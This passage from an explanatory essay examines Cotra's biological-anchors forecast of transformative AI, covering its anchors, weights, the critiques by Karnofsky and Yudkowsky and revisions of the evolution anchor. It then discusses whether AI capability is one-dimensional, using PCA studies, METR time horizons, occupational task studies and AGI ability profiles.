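*F* is the number of FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length and *P* is the number of parameters. The last term, *KP*<sup>α</sup>, is the number of data points needed. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. In an example elsewhere in the report, *K* is 1,700.

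Cotra considered any horizon length *H* from one second to several years plausible and called *H* the report's biggest source of uncertainty. The three neural-network anchors therefore use the same brain estimate, model size and data formula, and differ only in *H*.

| Neural-network anchor | Range of *H* | Middle value | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
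| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP |

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the pieces fit together.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Cotra's median | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s |
| Model's running compute | 10 × the brain | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second |
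| Parameters | about one for every 30 FLOP | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Data points | 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Length of each data point | 8.8 hours | 3.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> subjective seconds |
| Training compute | the product of *F*, *H* and the data points | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP |

This is about seven times Cotra's median of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>. Shah did a similar calculation with only 10<sup>13</sup> data points and got about a tenth of Cotra's median. Shah suspects the mismatch arises because Cotra's program multiplies whole probability distributions instead of their middle values. A comment on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gets 10<sup>35</sup> from 10<sup>14</sup> data points of 10<sup>5</sup> seconds each. These differences are small compared with the factor of ten million between the short and long anchors.

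Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly models learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. A transformative model would have to master new jobs or fields of research about as quickly as a person does. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that good by hand, so training would have to discover one. Natural selection seems to have produced such algorithms in animals, but it acted over whole generations, which lasted months or years. If developers need that long to see which of two models learns better, each data point lasts about a year.

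There are several ways to shorten the wait. People can reward behaviour that usually leads to good results later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together. Some long-term skills may matter less than they seem to. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played matches of about 20 minutes but trained with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

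Most useful work mixes skills with short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, the possible horizons run from one second to 32 years. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, but if it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years and training costs about 150,000 times as much. Cotra had no data to choose between such mixtures, and found that people's intuitions about them explained much of their disagreement over dates.

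### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate of training compute. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, and Cotra thought a model would need far more. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces and of how objects move. Cotra therefore multiplied the figure by about 1,000.

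Even 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP seemed too low to Cotra. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and several companies could have spent hundreds of times as much if they had expected a transformative model in return. Because none had done so, she ruled out anything below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and lowered the probability of anything between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10<sup>28</sup>.

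The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running compute and a horizon of one to 32 years, but takes its parameter count from the human genome, which contains 750 million bytes of information. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Cotra was sceptical, partly because the same approach seemed to underestimate the cost of training a smaller model. Suppose a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain could learn new video games as fast as a person. By the ordinary neural-network formula, training it would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. With a parameter count taken from the mouse genome, which is about the same size as ours, it would have cost only a little over $2 million, yet researchers had tried such things without success.

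The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra estimated this period at about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds and assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. With 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at any time, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup>, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

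| Anchor | Median training compute | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

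Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the cheapest training run that would work. The weights are personal judgements, as Cotra makes clear. They imply an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something cheaper would be enough, yet Cotra could see how a reasonable person might put that chance closer to a third. (Epoch AI's summary gives the short- and long-horizon anchors each other's weights.)

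### From FLOP to a year

All these amounts assume the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, starting from 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit based on what governments spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. Cotra chose a slower rate than the 16-month halving that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, expecting efficiency to be harder to improve on a task nobody had yet solved.

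The next table applies simplified versions of these trends to the medium-horizon anchor, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every 2.5 years from 2020 and GDP growing 3% a year from $21 trillion.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| 2035 | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $32 billion | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
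| 2045 | 10<sup>20</sup> | $440 billion | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

Somebody could afford the training run by about 2045. Cotra's projections give later dates, partly because prices and efficiency improve more slowly as they approach assumed limits.

Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor and combined the results using the weights. The resulting chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The chance can't exceed 90% this century, because Cotra assumed that no transformative model would arrive before 2100 if all six anchors were too low. The median depends mostly on the medium-horizon anchor, because the three anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%.

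Developers who can afford the compute might still fail to build the AI because they lack suitable data or training environments, or because a regulator or a disaster stops them. On the other hand, they might find a cheaper method, or build AI that transforms the economy without matching people at everything. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out, rounded the median to 2050, and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. Shah, who liked the report, dropped the genome anchor, made a few other changes and ended up with about 2055.

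### Using the anchors as a bound

Hardly anyone thinks developers will build transformative AI in the way these calculations describe. Even Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy and is one of the report's main defenders, expects a more gradual path. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he expects narrow AI systems to earn money, attract investment and data, and slowly take on broader work, until a combination of them automates enough research to transform the economy without any single enormous training run.

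The enormous run can be defended as a soft upper limit on the compute needed. Developers who could afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a year each could fall back on brute force if nothing cheaper had worked. Cotra makes the same argument about unknown methods: by the time one expensive route is affordable, somebody has probably found either that route or a better one. The report therefore estimates when compute will stop being the obstacle.

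Karnofsky contrasts the biological anchors with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and so produce a best guess. The biological anchors leave out influences that are almost certain to matter, so they are unsuitable for choosing the most likely year. But they can still show that some opinions would be hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range Karnofsky could sympathise with |
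|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Only some of these limits follow from the bounding argument. If brute force would work and somebody can afford it by 2060, a 5% probability of transformative AI by then is hard to justify. The 50% cap for 2036 needs another premise, because an upper limit on how long something can take doesn't show that it can't happen sooner. Karnofsky's premise is that fifteen years may be too short to solve the problems of data and training environments, and that there is no particular reason to expect an entirely new method in that time. Someone who thinks a cheaper method is likely can accept the whole calculation and still expect transformative AI much earlier.

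### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the approach itself in *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines* (December 2021), a fictional dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and other forecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander reviews the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Yudkowsky argues that brains, evolution and AI researchers use computation so differently that the amount one needs reveals little about how much the others need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Evolution tried random changes over hundreds of millions of years, whereas researchers can understand a problem and design a solution. Their first human-level AI might not have a parameter count or training run of the kind Cotra estimates. Moravec could have been right about the brain's computing power and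 still wrong about the date, because nobody knew what researchers could achieve with a given amount of computation.

Karnofsky replies that the comparison with watts fails. Power use would be worth studying if AI performance rose steadily with it, if AI had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if models were starting to see and recognise speech just as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. The scaling laws support this, but only within a given method. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against treating 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, or any other figure, as the fixed amount needed for human-level AI.

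One possible answer is that Cotra's projections already allow for better methods. As Alexander explains, a new invention is a more efficient way of doing something already possible, so it counts as algorithmic progress. Alexander also imagines a Victorian scientist using this logic to treat spaceflight as a matter of more efficient ships, since one could always stand a ship on its end and climb it. The example shows a weakness in this reasoning, because a steady halving of the compute required every two to three years describes refining a known method much better than switching to a new one. Cotra also capped the total gain at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

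A sudden improvement of that kind would bring the date forward, so it wouldn't undermine the upper limit. Yudkowsky's more serious challenge to the limit is that brute force might never work. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky suspects that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Extra computation would then barely improve the model, and the date when that computation became affordable would not be an upper limit. Karnofsky doesn't expect that exact design to succeed either, but thinks something fairly close to it would be a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

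Later models mostly support Karnofsky's view on this point, since they are still neural networks and are far more capable than GPT-4. Yudkowsky's narrower prediction is harder to judge, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning rather than larger pretraining runs. Nobody has trained anything close to the size of Cotra's medium- or long-horizon anchors, so it is still an assumption that brute force would be enough for them.

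They also disagree about the report's median. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", the observation that people tend to predict human-level AI about 30 years ahead, and notes that Cotra's 2020 report gives 2050. Karnofsky answers that the framework doesn't force that result. Karnofsky's own median was about 40 years away, and some people who had used the report expected 15 years or less. This range is good evidence that the method doesn't always produce the same answer, but it also shows how much each person's date depends on the weights they choose. Karnofsky accepts that if someone has other evidence that human-level AI will arrive early, the anchors give them no positive reason to expect it later.

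### How much computation did evolution use?

People have tried to revise the evolution anchor more than any other, partly because it sets the method's upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms.

| Critic | Criticism or alternative | Effect on the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Lin | Leaves out the environment, the animals' bodies and the search among brain designs | Higher, by an unknown amount |
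| Nuño Sempere | Leaves out the environment | Total still about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |
| A blogger called meanderingmoose | Simulate the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP |
| Ege Erdil | Derive a limit from the energy that reached the Earth | 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence may have needed a lot of luck | Up to a million times higher |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evolution is an inefficient way to search | Cut its weight to 3% |

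Lin is clearly right that simulating evolution requires an environment as well as neurons. Animals evolved by finding food, escaping predators and competing with one another, and they could do none of this if a computer simulated only their neurons. Lin doesn't think developers would have trouble building a suitable virtual world, but thinks running it could take a significant share of the total compute.

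The size of that share depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. The figure of 10<sup>60</sup> comes from the extreme case of simulating every molecule on Earth, but no sensible engineer would try to reproduce evolution that way. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation that evolution actually used from the computation that people would need for a similar search, and point out that the critics don't say which they mean. Cotra's upper limit depends on what people would need. They could reduce the computation by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability than nature did, but they would also need computation to run a virtual world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up.

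The argument about luck is harder to dismiss. Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. If only one planet in a million like ours produced intelligent life, a rerun of evolution would usually fail, and developers might need a million attempts. They could improve their odds by using what biologists already know about brains, but then they would no longer be repeating evolution.

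Ahuja and Schmidt revised Erdil's energy calculation. Erdil converted all the sunlight that has reached the Earth into FLOP at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for computation. Living things are far less efficient than that. Ahuja and Schmidt got 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP using the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the whole body's. They prefer the lower figure as an upper bound. It is a fifth of Cotra's estimate, which would bring the date forward by about six years if prices fell as fast as Cotra expected. Like Cotra's figure, it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment and to make any repeated attempts.

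Most of these revisions would hardly affect the overall forecast. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, and Karnofsky says it implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. It therefore contributes only about five percentage points to the 78% probability forecast for 2100, and much less to the probabilities for earlier dates. Even a millionfold increase in the anchor's compute estimate could lower the 2100 figure by no more than those five points.

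The revisions matter more for the claim that almost any method will be affordable by 2100. Karnofsky bases that claim partly on the projection that developers will be able to match the computation of every animal that ever lived. If repeating evolution takes 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, they won't come close. Yudkowsky considers evolution's total irrelevant, whatever its size, because researchers won't work as evolution did. Karnofsky replies that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution, so the total is still an upper limit on what they would need. That seems right if the total includes everything evolution needed, but a limit that high doesn't help in deciding between 2030 and 2050.

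By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt thought the report was less informative than it had been two years earlier. Forecasters had less need for a starting guess from biology because they could extrapolate from the growing abilities of real models.

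## Whether capability varies along one dimension or several

A time horizon, an ECI score and a FLOP count each rank all AI models in a single order. This works well if a model that is better at one thing is usually better at everything else. If not, a model's rank depends on which abilities the measure covers and how much weight it gives each one.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A writes good code but reads images badly, and model B does the opposite. Model C is better than both at both tasks.

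| | Programming | Images | Equal weights | Programming counts 60% | Images count 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| Model B | 50 | 90 | 70 | 66 | 74 |
| Model C | 95 | 92 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.2 |

A and B have the same average, but A is the better choice for writing software and B for processing scanned forms. A modest change in the weights puts either of them eight points ahead. Model C comes first under any weights because it beats both at everything. A single number therefore ranks two models reliably when one is better at everything, but otherwise the order depends on the weights.

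### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how much of the variation among models a single number can capture. A graph can show each model as a point, with its programming score on the horizontal axis and its image score on the vertical axis. If models that score well on one test usually score well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the line along which the cloud is most spread out. A model's position on that line is its score on the first component, which is a weighted sum of its two test scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. With twelve tests, the graph has twelve dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

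The first component explains more when the tests agree more closely. If researchers rescale *k* tests to have equal spread, and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the share it explains is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first principal component explains 82% of the variance in scores. If the tests are uncorrelated, it still explains 50% with two tests but only 8% with twelve, so the same share is stronger evidence of a single dimension when there are many tests.

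### What the studies found

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores published by developers and outside testers, and compared its results with an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

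| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. The last two rows come from factor analysis, which is similar to PCA. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that PCA treats all variation in scores, even measurement error, as potentially shared between tests, whereas factor analysis separates out the variation specific to one test. The percentages are therefore only roughly comparable.

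Even if the first component explains 79% of the variance, two models with identical overall scores can differ widely on a single test. If scores on a typical test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the part that the first component doesn't explain has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the two models could easily be 13 points apart on that test.

The first component explains less of the variation when the tests are more varied. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explains only about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI, which include scores on tests of operating a computer, watching videos and playing a factory-building game. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which makes the figure less certain.

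The second component in Epoch AI's data separates agentic tasks, such as using a computer to do office work, from visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but the ECI's prediction errors show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

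Krakauer's second component explains 7% of the variation. It separates school mathematics and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

General ability can also hide a trade-off between two skills. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines 12 benchmarks for skills such as judging space and movement from pictures. One component explains 55% of the variation. Raw scores on two of the tests, one on spatial reasoning in video and one on comparing several images, are almost uncorrelated. Among models of equal general ability, the correlation is −0.36, so models better at one tend to be worse at the other. The audit estimates general ability from nine other benchmarks. This avoids the negative correlations that subtracting the average of the same 12 tests would automatically produce.

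### How many dimensions are there?

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions capability has. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis cannot find an ability that none of the tests measures.

The answer also depends on the statistical criterion, and Zhu reached opposite conclusions from the same data. One criterion keeps a component only if it is stronger than those in random data of the same size. Zhu's second component had a strength of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so this criterion supports a single dimension.

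Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a model's average on the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and a similar gain appeared on seven of the eight other benchmarks. The gain disappeared with another family of prediction methods, though these fitted the data less well overall.

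These results are compatible. With only 96 entries, a second dimension may be too weak to distinguish from random noise yet still improve predictions slightly. The average is a good summary of these benchmarks, but it loses some information.

### The comparison with human intelligence

Psychologists have long argued about a similar pattern. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. Krakauer reports that the first component usually explains 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, a smaller share than in most of the AI studies.

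This doesn't show that AI models have a more general kind of intelligence than people. Spearman's successors mostly compared people of the same period, while the AI studies mix models from several years. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests will be correlated. Similarly, reading and arithmetic would look almost like one ability in a sample of children aged five to fifteen, because the older ones are better at both. The correlation would be much weaker in a sample of only ten-year-olds.

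Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the part that release date predicts. The main factor's share of the variation the tests share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Subtracting the trend may also remove too much, since later models really are better.

Krakauer looked at separate periods instead, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that general ability has begun to split, with some models better at long chains of reasoning and others at broad recall. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so even with random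 scores the first component would explain at least a third of the variation, and usually much more.

A strong first component also doesn't show why test scores are correlated. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy behind every performance. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson countered that scores could be correlated because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also draw on. Others have since suggested that separate abilities help one another develop. All of these theories can account for similar correlations.

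Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why AI models' scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they fund work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

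Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because they might buy such data even if the gains also spread to other tasks. A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

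Whether capability varies along one dimension or several matters when extrapolating a trend. If one general capability underlies the different skills (the "deep" case), progress on tested skills should carry over to untested ones. If skills improve together only because developers invest in each of them (the "contingent" case), the index will keep rising only while that investment continues, and a skill that nobody invests in could fall far behind.

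### Time horizons in different fields

METR measured the time horizon mostly on software tasks, then compared horizons in other fields in July 2025. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), those shorter horizons were growing at similar rates.

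A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons double every seven months in both fields, models are three to four years behind on screen tasks. Models can also have short horizons for physical work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

*Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best models at the time completed little more than 40%. Yet models could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

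Models generally do worse on longer tasks in METR's own set, but this may not hold even for other software tasks. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

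Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested the link between length and difficulty across most of the US economy. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. This left more than 6,000 tasks, all at least partly based on text. They tested 41 models, and people with experience in the relevant job rated more than 60,000 answers. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers met this standard.

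| Job family | Success rate | Change in log-odds when a task is ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | +0.06 (not significant) |

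The high score for maintenance and repair covers only the text-based part of that work, such as writing reports. In about half of the 22 job families, longer tasks were not measurably harder for models (last column). This is stronger evidence against a single time horizon for all work than the variation in success rates between families.

Across all the tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a drop of 1.08. If the success rate at one length is 60%, the rate for tasks ten times as long would be 53% on the flatter curve and 34% on METR's.

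With a slope of 0.27, the curve is so flat that the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 80% horizon would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter on METR's tasks.

The slope of the curve relating success rate to task length also affects doubling times. Mertens and colleagues found that task length at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates, but they warn that almost any improvement looks like rapid doubling when the curve is nearly flat. The same gain in log-odds of success produces four times as many doublings at a slope of 0.27 as at 1.08. They therefore prefer to report success rates, which for frontier models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Doubling times are hard to compare between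 fields unless the curves are equally steep.

The flat curve might partly reflect poor estimates of how long the tasks take. Mertens and colleagues calculate that these estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's, and they consider errors that large implausible. The format is a more serious concern, because each task came with all the necessary information and limited answers to 700 words. A job that takes a person 20 hours may be much easier when someone else has gathered the material and the result fits on two pages. The study is good evidence that the relation between task length and success differs between kinds of work, but weaker evidence that models find long jobs almost as easy as short ones.

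### Reliability and cost

A ranking by 50% horizon doesn't show how reliable the models are. In Mertens and colleagues' data, frontier models in 2024 reached a 60% success rate on tasks about an hour and a half long, but through late 2025 they reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

Cost can reverse a ranking as well. Suppose one model is cheap and the other is more reliable.

| | Cheap model | Reliable model |
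|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of each attempt | $1 | $5 |
| Cost of each good result if checking is free | $2 | $6.25 |
| Cost of each good result if checking costs $10 | $22 | $18.75 |

The cheap model is the better choice if a program can check the work for free, and the reliable one is better if a person has to check it. A capability score isn't enough to choose between them, because it excludes the cost of each attempt and each check. Epoch AI's analysis also combines a model's different reasoning settings by taking its best score on each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but the best score may come from a setting that few users would pay for.

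### The case for keeping one number

A single number can still be useful, because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations. Newer models tend to do better across subjects, just as older children do, so a wide range of release dates raises correlations in the same way as a wide range of ages.

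That warning weakens the case for using one number to choose between this month's models, but not for using one to follow progress over many years, such as the progress since GPT-2. Models released several years apart usually resemble C and A in the example above, with the newer one ahead on nearly everything, so hardly any choice of weights would reverse their order. Two leading models released in the same month are more likely to resemble A and B.

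A single number per model also takes less data to estimate. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for their 179 models, and measuring ten separate abilities would have meant estimating 1,790 numbers for the models alone. They acknowledge that capability isn't really one number and say they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative.

### Keeping a profile instead

The best-known attempt to measure abilities separately is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI out of ten on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results.

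| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores on individual abilities are more informative than the 30-point rise in the total. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, while three abilities didn't improve at all. GPT-5 still scored zero on storing new memories, so it couldn't keep learning from experience as an employee does. An index that doesn't measure this ability wouldn't show the gap.

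Adding up the ten scores brings back the problem of weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

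Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the scores on the separate abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a high score can fully make up for a low one. Lower values of *p* penalise uneven profiles more. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a slightly different starting total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

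The geometric mean's penalty for a weak ability makes sense if a job needs every ability at once, since a brilliant analyst who forgets each conversation may be unable to run a project. But the size of the penalty depends on an arbitrary choice. Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise it to about 39%, even though GPT-5's memory would be no better.

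Profiles have drawbacks too. If two models each score higher on five abilities, a profile can't rank them unless someone decides how much each ability counts. Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of tasks that people can check by hand, not an automatic test, so tracking dozens of models would take much more work than updating the ECI. Their scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later advance could raise a model's mathematics score. The abilities that vary separately among people may also differ from those that vary separately among AI models.

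The overall score is more practical for tracking a long-run trend. A profile with separate scores for each ability, preferably without a total, is more useful for deciding what a model can be trusted to do or what still prevents it from doing a whole job.

### Why compute hides the same differences

A FLOP count doesn't show what the computation was for. Two developers could each use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one mostly on code and the other mostly on images and video, and end up with models like A and B.

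*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly model size affects different skills. Size isn't the same as training compute, but training a larger model on the same text takes proportionally more FLOP. The paper analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and separates general ability from the abilities specific to each benchmark. Size predicted general ability very consistently, with a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ordinary benchmark scores, the reliability was only 0.53, which means that the benefit of size varied between benchmarks and kinds of model by almost as much as the average benefit. In some cases, scores rose with size on one benchmark and fell on another.

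Kearns reached a compatible result by removing the effect of model size from benchmark scores. This lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, as Zhu reports. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it has other causes.

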